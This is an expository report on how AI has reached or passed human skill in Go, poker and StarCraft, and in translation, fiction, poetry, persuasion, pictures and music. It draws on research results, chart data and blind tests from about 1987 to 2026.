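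AI Impacts estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years to cross the range of human skill, passing beginner level before 1987 and the best players in 2017. The start date is uncertain because early programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. The last stage was very quick. AlphaGo first beat a professional in October 2015 and beat one of the greatest players five months later. Fifteen months after its first win, it was winning every game against leading professionals. In chess, by comparison, more than eight years passed between Deep Thought's win over Larsen and Deep Blue's win over Kasparov.

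Go programs moved quickly from professional level to the top partly because professionals differ little in strength. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* treats each amateur grade as worth one handicap stone and each professional grade as a third of a stone. On that scale, Fan Hui, a 2 dan professional, was only about 2⅓ stones below the top, while the whole range from 30 kyu is about 38 stones. For most of those 30 years, programs were too weak to concern professionals. If a craft has a similarly narrow range at the top, a machine's first professional-quality piece may come only a year or two before its first masterpiece.

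### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

Handicap games give a rough estimate of how fast programs improved. At the end of 1997, three trainee professionals, whom computer-go.info rates at 6 dan, each gave the leading program 11 stones. The program won two of the three games, which puts it at about 6 kyu. In March 2013, Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, a 9 dan professional, with a four-stone handicap, which puts it between 5 and 6 dan. Programs had therefore gained about ten grades in fifteen years, and at that rate the remaining three and a half grades to 9 dan would have taken until 2018. The estimate is fragile because it depends on four games and Ishida's best years were in the 1970s, but it is much closer to the truth than "many decades".

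AlphaGo therefore reached the top about two years ahead of the trend line. Its lead over other programs was larger. Running on one machine, it gave Crazy Stone a four-stone handicap and won 77% of their games. That implies a lead of roughly four and a half grades, or about seven years of progress at the earlier rate.

Extra hardware during play explains only a small part of this. The version that played Fan Hui used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, compared with 48 and 8 for the single-machine version. With more than twenty times the hardware, it won 77% of its games against the single-machine version, an advantage of less than one grade. Even the single machine was powerful by the standards of computer Go, where a 2014 event used two-core laptops. But if Crazy Stone had gained as much from better hardware as AlphaGo did, most of the gap would have remained.

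After 2016, Go programs became stronger while using less hardware. AlphaGo Lee used 48 of Google's specialised neural network chips and Master used only four, but Master's rating was about 1,100 points higher. At their usual pace, chess programs would have taken over twenty years to gain that much, although ratings based largely on games between versions of one program can exaggerate such gaps. Much of the gain came from new network designs. In tests, one change to the architecture added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks added about another 600.

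AlphaGo broke the trend in playing strength, even after accounting for the hardware used in matches. It is harder to tell whether the computation used in training explains the break. DeepMind used far more of it than earlier Go programmers could, and forecasters had no long record of training budgets from which to project the result. According to computer-go.info, extra processing power made little difference to Go programs from about 2000 to 2006, until Monte Carlo tree search gave them a way to use it. A forecaster in 2014 would have had to guess that neural networks would let programs benefit from even more computation, and that a company as rich as Google would pay for it.

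### Poker and hidden information

Go players see the whole board, but poker players can't see each other's cards, so the best move depends on what an opponent might hold and on what one's own bets reveal. In 2001 Schaeffer rated his group's poker program, Poki, as a strong intermediate player at best. He thought that among players who knew the basics equally well, modelling each opponent's habits could matter more than any other strategic principle.

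Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University designed Libratus, the program that beat the best specialists in two-player poker. It relied mainly on approximating an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat on average. Such a strategy includes bluffing. Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot and a player bets another 100, holding either a certain winner or a worthless hand. The opponent must risk 100 chips to win 200. If one bet in three is a bluff, the opponent gains nothing on average by either calling or folding. The opponent can profit by always calling if the player bluffs more often than that, and can safely fold if the player bluffs less often.

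Full poker is far too large to solve this way by hand. Libratus computed its strategy by playing a simplified version of the game against itself an enormous number of times and raising the probability of choices that would have done better. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals. It won by about 15 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hundred hands.

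The length of the match mattered because a lucky run of cards can hide a large difference in skill. Schaeffer recounts that in 1984 a program called Orac was ahead of a former world champion after an hour and a quarter, when the organisers stopped the match for a press conference. He thought it highly unlikely that Orac was as good as such small samples suggested.

In 2019 Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, winning about 5 big blinds per hundred hands over 10,000 hands. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average, so the claim that Pluribus was better than the professionals depends more on the test. That test was less decisive than Libratus's, because the margin was only about twice its standard error even after an adjustment for luck.

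### StarCraft and the question of fairness

StarCraft is a war game in which each player gathers resources, builds an army and commands dozens of units at once. Much of the map is hidden, and there are no turns, so slow players fall behind. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) dates the start of the crossing to the game's release in 1998, when its built-in computer opponent could already challenge an untrained person. This date is generous because the built-in opponent had information that human players don't have.

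In December 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional StarCraft players, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. It had learned first from recordings of human games, then from matches between many versions of itself. Individual versions had played the equivalent of up to 200 years.

Players objected that the contests weren't fair. AlphaStar could take in everything visible on the map at once, while a human has to move the view from one part to another. On average it gave fewer commands per minute than a professional, but in battles it could briefly give over a thousand a minute, more precisely than any human could with a mouse. It also played only one of the game's three races. MaNa won a later game against a version that had to move its view as he did.

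DeepMind responded by restricting AlphaStar's view and rate of commands, and entered it anonymously on the public ranking system. By autumn 2019 it had reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races, and ranked above 99.8% of players. About 200 in every 100,000 players could still have been better. AI Impacts' description of the 2018 level as "high professional" therefore fits better than "superhuman", the label used in Korzekwa (2020), another version of the same estimate.

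StarCraft is the only one of these games where manual speed is part of the skill, and the argument over whether AlphaStar competed fairly was largely about this physical side of play. AlphaStar sent commands directly to the game instead of moving a mouse, so its wins are evidence about decisions and timing but not about manual control.

### What made these games tractable

Schaeffer wrote in 2001 that games suit AI research because their rules are fixed, their scope is limited and their players interact in well-defined ways. AlphaGo Zero used no human games, but it still depended on fixed rules. Its programmers gave it the exact rules of Go, so it could work out the position after any sequence of moves without error.

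The team also gave the program a way to score finished games of Go. Human scoring rules don't work if play stops before the borders of each territory are settled, so the team chose rules that a computer can apply to any final position. After that, nobody had to judge the quality of a move. Poker is scored automatically in chips, and the StarCraft software determines the winner. Luck affects individual poker hands, but a program can play enough of them for it to average out.

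Game-playing programs could get a lot of practice quickly. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days of training. At about 0.4 seconds a move and 150 moves a game, playing them one at a time would have taken over nine years, so more than a thousand games must have been running at once. A person who played five games a day for fifty years would finish about 91,000. A violin maker may spend weeks on one instrument, has to ask players how it sounds, and can't undo a cut in the wood.

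## Translation, poetry, fiction and persuasion, 2016 to 2026

### How language models write

Programs that write poems or translations have learned mostly from human writing and human opinions, because there is no rule for judging whether a poem or translation is good. A Go program, by contrast, could play millions of games and learn from the exact result of each.

A language model is a large neural network that continues text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every word (or piece of a word) that could come next. It then picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. After "the carpenter picked up his", it might give "hammer" 20%, "tools" 15% and "chisel" 5%. When the training text continues with "chisel", training makes "chisel" slightly more likely in similar places. After training on a vast amount of human writing, the model produces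 fluent sentences on almost any subject.

Developers then train the model on human ratings. People compare two answers to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Developers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen texts, such as one novelist's books.

A language model trained only to predict text tends to write the way people usually write, and most writing is ordinary. AlphaGo also began by copying human moves, but it could then be trained to win. The closest equivalent for a language model is training it to earn high ratings, and people disagree about which writing deserves them.

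### The dispute over parity in translation

Hassan, Aue and colleagues at Microsoft claimed in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did, and significantly better than non-professionals recruited online. They tested it on articles from the 2017 edition of WMT, an annual conference where researchers compare translation systems.

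Five months later, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk tested the claim on the same task in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018). Raters compared human and machine translations for accuracy and fluency, either as isolated sentences or as whole documents, and preferred the human translations more strongly when they saw whole documents. Some errors can't be seen in a single sentence. For example, Chinese often leaves out the subject, so a system that translates one sentence at a time may change a minister from "he" to "she" halfway through an article, even though each sentence reads well alone. Claims of superhuman translation followed at WMT in 2019, and *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) re-examined them.

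WMT later produced better evidence. Its annotators mark the errors in each translation, and they treat the human version as one more entrant. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, list where the human translations finished:

| Year | Languages | Place of the human translation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English to German | 1st and 3rd of 16 |
| 2022 | English to Russian | 1st of 16 |
| 2022 | English to Chinese | 1st of 13 |
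| 2023 | English to German | 1st of 13 |
| 2023 | Hebrew to English | 1st of 13 |
| 2023 | Chinese to English | 12th of 16 |
| 2024 | English to German | 6th and 9th of 19 |
| 2024 | English to Spanish | 8th of 15 |
| 2024 | Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 |

A human translation came first in five of the six contests in 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three in 2024. Two of the contests included two human translations.

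The 2024 results are stronger evidence of parity than of superiority. If a human translation and the leading systems were equally good, the human translation would usually rank somewhere among them, and the top system would have come first partly by chance. One or two translations also don't represent the best translators in a language. Kim and colleagues note that quality varies with the translator and is hard to verify, and annotators found errors in 19% to 87% of the human-translated segments, depending on the contest. The annotators are fallible too. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that agreement between human annotators was often poor and varied with the languages, the subject and the marking scheme.

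Even so, the best systems had probably caught up with ordinary professional translation in those three language pairs by 2024, about six years after Microsoft made the first claim of parity, which was based on a test that was too easy.

Books are harder to translate than news. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), avid fiction readers compared professional and AI translations of 8,000-word excerpts. In close reading, they preferred the human version in 522 of 772 cases (68%), equivalent to a lead of about 130 Elo points. In ordinary, immersive reading, they preferred it in 19 of 30 cases; chance alone would favour the human version at least this strongly about one time in ten. The readers struggled to tell which version was which. But the AI translations varied more in quality within a book, so a test on a single good page could miss the difference.

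### Poems and conversations that pass as human

The best-known experiment on poems, which *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) cites, is by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery. They reported in the title of their 2024 *Scientific Reports* article that AI poetry is "indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably". Their readers were not experts, so the result shows that AI poems can please people who don't usually read much poetry, but it is weaker evidence of how poets or critics would judge them.

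A large set of poems also shows habits that are easy to miss in one or two. Walsh and colleagues (2024) compared 5,760 poems by GPT models with 3,874 by people. According to the summary in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), the models could write correct verse in various forms but kept returning to rhyme, four-line stanzas, iambic metre, the word "we" and a narrow vocabulary. Regular rhyme may help a poem with casual readers and hurt it with people who read contemporary poetry, much of which doesn't rhyme.

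The Turing test is a discrimination test for conversation by text. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used a three-party version, in which the judge talks to a person and a model and then decides which is the person. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Finnish experiment based on the expectation that a less widely spoken language and its culture would make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times, so the model passed by the preregistered criterion. With so few games, though, judges could still be able to identify the machine about two-thirds of the time.

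Even a clear pass would put a model level with ordinary people in conversation, not with a great interviewer or wit.

### Short fiction

In fiction, researchers have come closer to testing AI against a leading practitioner. *Pron vs Prompt* (Marco et al., 2024), modelled on Deep Blue's match with Kasparov, set GPT-4 against the Argentine novelist Patricio Pron. Both wrote short stories to the same titles, and critics and literary scholars judged Pron's clearly better. Also in 2024, Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues had professional writers assess stories with a set of creativity tests. Stories by successful authors passed three to ten times as many of the tests as AI stories did.

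In both experiments, the models worked from instructions alone. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested whether fine-tuning would change the result. Humans and models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The humans were 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, who earned $75 a passage and had no time limit. These writers and 516 college-educated general readers recruited online judged the passages blind, and no writer judged their own work.

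In the first part, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro imitated 50 authors, using the same brief as the human writers: 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of what to write. For the second part, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained each copy to reproduce the passages from the descriptions. They left the passages used as the basis for the test out of the training set.

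Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which look more dramatic than the choices behind them. If judges choose the AI passage with probability p, the odds for the AI are p/(1 − p) and the odds for the human are (1 − p)/p. Dividing the first by the second gives

OR = (p / (1 − p))²

The trained writers' odds ratio for quality in the first part was 0.13, which the paper describes as roughly an eightfold preference for human text. The square root of 0.13 is about 0.36, and 0.36/1.36 gives a p of about 0.27. They therefore chose the AI passage about 27% of the time, or a little more than one time in four. All the results, converted in this way, are:

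| Judges | AI method | AI closer to the author's style | AI better written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | instructions only | 29% | 27% |
| General readers | instructions only | 51% | 57% |
| Trained writers | fine-tuned | 74% | 58% |
| General readers | fine-tuned | 80% | 70% |

In the first set of passages, trained writers strongly preferred the human work, while general readers had no clear preference on style and thought the AI passages slightly better written. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI. This may be partly because fine-tuning removed clichés and other common features of AI prose. Pangram, a leading AI detector, recognised 97% of the passages written from instructions but only 3% of those written after fine-tuning.

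The trained writers also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement, the trained writers scored 0.41 on quality in the first part and 0.67 in the second, while the general readers scored 0.08 and 0.12. Trained writers evidently share a standard to some extent, whereas the figures of 57% and 70% average over very different tastes.

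The fine-tuned model had a real but narrow lead among trained writers, who preferred its passages 58% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 55 Elo points. The 28 writers it competed against were good, and some have since won major fellowships and contracts with large publishers. But they were paid to imitate other people's styles, which is not what they trained for. The experiment didn't compare the quality of the AI passages with Rushdie's or Atwood's own writing, so it couldn't show that the AI writes as well as the authors it imitates. It also tested only 30 fine-tuned passages, one per author, each against three human ones.

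A New York Times quiz reached many more people but had a weaker design. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out that the model that wrote the AI passages also chose the human ones, and it considers some of the human passages not especially good. FlowingData (2026), a site about data and statistics, noted that short, isolated passages don't require sustained coherence, and guessed that longer ones would favour human writers.

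Blind tests might also exaggerate how well AI fiction would do with readers who knew its origin. The first evidence is mixed. In *Know Your Author* (2026), readers rated stories labelled as human 4.72 on average, those labelled as AI 4.52 and those without a label 4.37. These differences were not statistically significant and were small compared with the spread of about 1.4 points among readers. However, an experiment of this size could easily miss a modest penalty for the AI label.

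### Whole novels

A novelist has to sustain a plot, characters and a reader's interest over perhaps 100,000 words, and short tests don't measure this ability. In 2025 Chakrabarty and colleagues thought no language model could yet balance coherence, theme and plot over thousands of words without human help.

Coherence has improved since then. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words. Their program keeps a running record of the characters, past events and what still has to happen in the plot, and gives it to the model as it writes. They found no noticeable loss of consistency or writing quality as the stories grew longer. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026), however, describes long fiction as a challenge for many models, especially open-source ones, and its stories of 6,500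 to 9,400 words were generated one chapter at a time.

The quality of long texts is hard to measure because a novel takes many hours to read, so researchers often use other language models as judges. In *From Personas to Plot* (2026), for example, two small models scored stories of 20 and 100 pages, and people checked a sample of the judgements. This is risky because AI judges seem to favour AI writing. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared human and AI judges on stories written by people and by AI. Human judges, working blind, found a significant difference on only two of eleven qualities, authenticity and elaboration, and preferred the AI stories on both. The AI judge's scores differed on all eleven and were strongly biased towards the AI stories.

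The gap between AI judges and human readers also appears in longer fiction. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), an AI judge scored 15 long stories an average of 5.7 points out of 100 higher than human readers did. Its scores matched theirs least on style and creativity, where the correlation was only 0.38. But human ratings aren't a reliable standard either. In *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), people rated AI-written books averaging 49,000 words after reading five sampled passages from each, and their agreement with each other was only 0.17, where 1 is complete agreement.

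Most of this work compares one AI method or model with another. A test against the best humans would have readers finish complete novels by AI and by leading authors without knowing which were which. None of these experiments did that, but they do show that a model can now write a coherent book-length story, which many human beginners can't.

### The objection that AI writing is all alike

Blind tests usually present texts singly or in pairs, so they can't show whether a writer produces nearly the same thing every time. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) argues that a language model gives similar answers when people repeat an open-ended request, and that models from different companies also give similar answers to each other.

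Training on human ratings could cause this, as a small calculation shows. In a standard form of such training, the developer tries to raise the average rating while limiting how far the model moves from its original habits. The best compromise gives a text y the probability

P_new(y) = P_old(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the text's rating, β sets how strongly training resists change, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model writes three endings to a story with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, and raters prefer the first to either of the others 73% of the time. In the usual model of such choices, this corresponds to a rating one point higher. With β = 0.5, the weight of the first ending becomes 0.40 × e², or about 2.96, while the other two stay at 0.35 and 0.25. The new probability of the first is 2.96/3.56, or 83%. More than a quarter of the raters' choices went against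 that ending, but the model now uses it five times out of six.

Experiments fit this explanation. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compared 1,389 very short stories from models at different stages of training and found that the stages after basic prediction made the writing more predictable. A review, *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), cites evidence that people who write essays with models trained on ratings produce less varied work than people who use the original versions. Clever prompting may not help much. In *IDEAFix* (2026), which studied ideas rather than prose, prompting made individual ideas more unusual, but the collection as a whole still clustered around digital technology.

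*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) is a detailed reply to Jiang and colleagues. It argues that texts can be called similar only relative to a baseline, and that the original study's baseline was too weak. Answers to the same prompt share a subject, and perhaps a house style, even when they express different ideas. The reply also disputes the conclusion that developers must change how they train models, since users could try simpler remedies when generating the text.

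A later study, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), partly meets the demand for a comparison with humans. It tested 23 models in 13 languages and plotted their answers alongside human answers to the same prompts. The models' answers formed dense clusters, while the human answers were spread thinly over the same area. The finding that a single model repeats itself held under several measures of similarity. But the human answers to each prompt came from many people. To judge whether a model can equal one writer, it would be fairer to compare it with a single novelist answering the same prompt fifty times, who would also repeat herself.

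Individual companies' models have recognisable writing styles. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) used short stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right company for 98% of the texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which weakens the claim that all models write alike.

People who rely on instinct to spot AI prose may make serious mistakes. In 2026 critics accused Jamir Nazir, a regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, of using AI. Prospect's *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines* reports that the Commonwealth Foundation investigated, was satisfied that he had not used it, and made him the overall winner.

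Sameness is therefore a bigger obstacle to AI replacing novelists in general than to AI matching one of them. A thousand books from one model could be duller than a thousand by different people, even if each of the model's books did well in a blind test. The fine-tuning experiment also suggests that the usual AI style isn't fixed, since training separately on each author removed most of what the detector recognised.

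### Persuasion against experts

Persuasion is easier to measure than literary quality because people can report their opinions before and after a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, without being told which, for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to persuade by giving information.

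The debaters were a strong group. All 56 had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. These are the main results, with shifts of opinion measured against a neutral chat:

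| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they used more facts, but their one-point improvement was not statistically significant, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

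No individual debater stood out as better than the AI. The highest estimate for any individual was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for the AI. These estimates pull unusual scores towards the group average because each debater had only about 18 conversations in the first experiment. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance.

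Much of the AI's advantage came from speed. It sent 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers restricted the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of less than two points either way. The limit also cut the AI's checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across groups and conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, whether or not the claims were true.

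StarCraft players raised a similar complaint about AlphaStar's bursts of rapid commands. Speed is an advantage in a text campaign, and there is no reason to remove it when assessing that use. The restricted test is more informative about skill at choosing and phrasing an argument, and in that test the AI tied with the best humans in the study.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3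 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

The contest suited the AI in some ways, because it was in text, between strangers, and the humans couldn't paste in prepared answers. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that salespeople, negotiators and politicians might do better, as might people whom the audience already trusts. For formal debate, Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) report in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* that expert debate coaches preferred their system's arguments and evidence to human ones, though this is the developers' own claim.

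### Which targets AI has met

For each kind of writing, the evidence on the five targets is as follows:

| Kind of writing | Average person | Typical professional | Best alive | Reliably | More cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General translation | yes | yes, in three language pairs | not shown | not shown | very likely |
| Literary translation | very likely | close, but behind | no | no | very likely |
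| Poems | yes, for non-expert readers | not shown | not shown | no | very likely |
| Casual conversation | yes | not applicable | not shown | not shown | very likely |
| Passages of up to 450 words | yes | yes, after fine-tuning | not shown | partly | yes, before editing |
| Novels | probably | not shown | not shown | not shown | for raw text only |
| Persuasion by text | yes | yes | yes, among those tested | yes | very likely |

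Only fiction has a direct cost estimate. Chakrabarty and colleagues put the median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words at $81, compared with $25,000 for the same length at the rates they paid their writers. The $81 covers only raw text, which somebody still has to turn into a book. For persuasion, the researchers paid canvassers £140 an hour, or about £23 for ten minutes, in which time a model would need to write only about 1,500 words.

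The answer for passages of fiction is "partly" because the results varied by author. With both groups of readers combined, the fine-tuned AI beat the human writers on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, and the lead was statistically significant for 21. The answer for persuasion is "yes" because the AI led on all ten policies. Persuasion is also the only kind of writing here for which an experiment compared AI with several people near the top of the field and AI outperformed them all.

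## Pictures and music, 2018 to 2026

### How the generators work

Programs that make pictures and music learn from human work, as language models do, and they have no rule for telling whether the result is good. Most picture generators since 2022 have been diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to existing pictures and have a neural network estimate the noise they added. The trained network can then make a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it a little at a time.

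*Weighted Support Points from Random Measures* (2025) gives the formula for adding the noise:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

x_0 is the original picture, written as a list of numbers for its pixel colours, and x_t is the same picture after t steps of noise. The noise, ε, is a list of random numbers, one for each entry in x_0, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. β_s is the strength of the noise added at step s, and ᾱ_t ("alpha-bar") is the product (1 − β_1)(1 − β_2)…(1 − β_t), which shrinks as t grows. Typically β rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. With 1,000 steps, the formula multiplies the original by about 0.95 after 100 steps, 0.28 after 500 and 0.006 at the end, which leaves almost nothing but noise.

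Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.8, on a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, and its noise is −0.5. After 500 steps its value is 0.28 × 0.8 + 0.96 × (−0.5), or about −0.26. If the network predicts the noise exactly, subtracting 0.96 times the prediction and dividing by 0.28 gives 0.8. If it predicts −0.4, the result is 0.46. The division magnifies errors more when the original is fainter, so the program removes only part of the noise, then runs the network again on the slightly cleaner picture. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026) explains that a new picture starts as pure noise. There is therefore no original to recover, and different noise leads to a different picture.

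Text steers this process because the network receives each training picture's caption along with the noisy picture. When someone uses the generator, their request replaces the caption at every step. Many generators strengthen the text's effect by running the network with and without the text and multiplying the difference. If the network's guess for a pixel's noise is 0.3 with the text and 0.2 without it, and the multiplier is 7, the program uses 0.2 + 7 × 0.1 = 0.9. A higher multiplier makes pictures follow the text more closely but vary less.

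This basic training rewards likeness to existing pictures rather than quality, so people supply much of the judgement afterwards by generating many pictures and keeping the best.

Early music programs mostly produced notes for somebody else to play. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) describes the move from notes to sound as a major technical leap. Three minutes of CD-quality stereo contain about 16 million numbers, so many systems first compress recordings into a much shorter series of codes. They either predict the codes one after another, as a language model predicts words, or start from noise and remove it, as a picture generator does. Another network turns the codes back into sound. The user describes the style and often supplies the lyrics, and the system has to keep the singer, key and tempo consistent for minutes.

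### An auction, two competitions and the charts

*Portrait of Edmond de Belamy* sold at Christie's for $432,500 in 2018, far above the auction house's estimate of $7,000 to $10,000. A French group called Obvious made it with a neural network trained on about 15,000 historical portraits. The network was not a diffusion model. Christie's advertised the portrait as the work of an algorithm, so the price is not evidence that buyers would have chosen it from a group of unlabelled portraits.

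In 2022 Jason Allen won a first prize for digital art at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. He made it with the image generator Midjourney, writing hundreds of prompts and choosing among the results. The judges hadn't realised that Midjourney was an AI program, but later said they would have given him the prize anyway. He was competing only against other emerging artists in one state.

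The German photographer Boris Eldagsen faced stronger competition in 2023. His AI-generated picture *The Electrician* won a category of the Sony World Photography Awards' open competition, which judges single images from anyone who enters. He turned the prize down, saying he had entered to find out whether competitions were ready for such pictures. The organisers replied that he had told them about the AI before they announced the award, so it isn't clear to what extent he fooled anyone. Both prizes show that an AI picture selected by a person could beat the other entries in a competition.

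Songs have since reached several charts run by the American magazine Billboard:

| Period | Act and song | Chart | Position | What the chart counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| autumn 2025 | Xania Monet, "Let Go, Let God" | Hot Gospel Songs | 3 | streams, radio and sales in one genre |
| November 2025 | Xania Monet | Adult R&B Airplay | 30 | radio plays in one format |
| November 2025 | Breaking Rust, "Walk My Walk" | Country Digital Song Sales | 1 | paid downloads in one genre |
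| summer 2026 | Fenix Flexin, "Rubberz" | Hot 100 | 58 | streams, radio and sales in all genres |

The number one is the least impressive of these, because most people now stream music and a song needs few buyers to lead a download chart. TRT World's *AI-generated country song tops US digital sales chart* reports that Breaking Rust has never claimed to use AI. Commentators inferred it from the project's AI visuals and the lack of a named singer. The gospel hit was partly human work. Vice's *At least one AI generated artist has appeared on the Billboard charts* reports that the songwriter Telisha Jones writes Xania Monet's lyrics and uses a generator for the music.

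Among songs attributed to AI, Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" did best on the Hot 100, the most important chart. Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026) reports that another producer reproduced the song's vocal style with Treblo, a music generator. Treblo's detector then rated the original recording "very likely" to have been made with Treblo, and the company claims the detector wrongly flags fewer than one song in 10,000. Flexin first denied using AI, then admitted it but maintained that AI had nothing to do with the recording process, according to Complex's *Fenix Flexin Does U-Turn, Says He Did Use AI*. Complex still calls "Rubberz" the first fully AI-generated song on the Hot 100.

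These hits come from a huge number of attempts. The generator Suno alone makes 7 million songs a day, according to a company presentation cited in Music Times' *How AI-Generated Songs Are Changing the Music Landscape and Challenging Musicians* (2026). The streaming service Deezer (2025) reported that fully AI-generated tracks made up over a third of its new uploads but only about 0.5% of its streams, and that up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent. Most human songs also find few listeners, but a handful of hits from so many songs is weak evidence that AI can reliably write good songs.

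Chart positions may also become less useful as evidence, because if a chart excludes AI recordings, their absence from it will show nothing about their quality. Tate's *Major labels call for AI slop songs to be banned* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the major record labels called for charts around the world to exclude AI songs. A month later, Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) objected that new labelling and chart rules covered generated recordings but ignored songs written with AI's help.

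### Blind tests of pictures

In autumn 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander asked his readers which of 50 pictures were made by humans and which by AI, and he reported the results in Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* The 24 human works included paintings by Gauguin, Klee, Basquiat and Hockney, along with digital illustrations. The 26 AI pictures came largely from hobbyists, and Alexander rejected submissions with obvious faults such as garbled text or misshapen hands. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed the answers of all 11,123 participants. The median score was 60%. Participants judged AI pictures to be human 42% of the time and human pictures to be human 63% of the time.

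Many people judged by style, although Alexander had warned them not to. They mistook every AI-generated Impressionist picture for human work, and they mistook the only human one, Gauguin's *Entrance to the Village of Osny*, for AI work.

Alexander concluded that most people slightly preferred AI art. Among the 9,152 people who named a favourite and had judged its origin, 55.6% chose an AI picture, but AI pictures made up 52% of the set. The average AI picture was about 16% more likely to be somebody's favourite than the average human one, equivalent to a lead of about 25 Elo points. The ranking also depended on the mix of styles. AI made six of the ten most popular pictures, but only four of the top ten when Impressionist pictures are excluded.

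The narrow lead over Gauguin and Basquiat is less remarkable than it may seem, because the test didn't measure everything that made them famous. People saw only one work by each, on a screen, which doesn't convey a painting's size and surface. Alexander also avoided human works that AI couldn't easily imitate, such as tangles of wrestling bodies. The result does show that the best AI pictures, as selected by people, could please online readers about as much as respected human ones.

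Professional artists were harder to fool. They scored 66% on average, and those who also hated AI art scored 68%. Five people identified 49 of the 50 pictures correctly. Someone with a 66% chance on each picture would do that well about once in 40 million attempts, so these five either were much better than the typical artist at recognizing AI art or already knew some of the answers.

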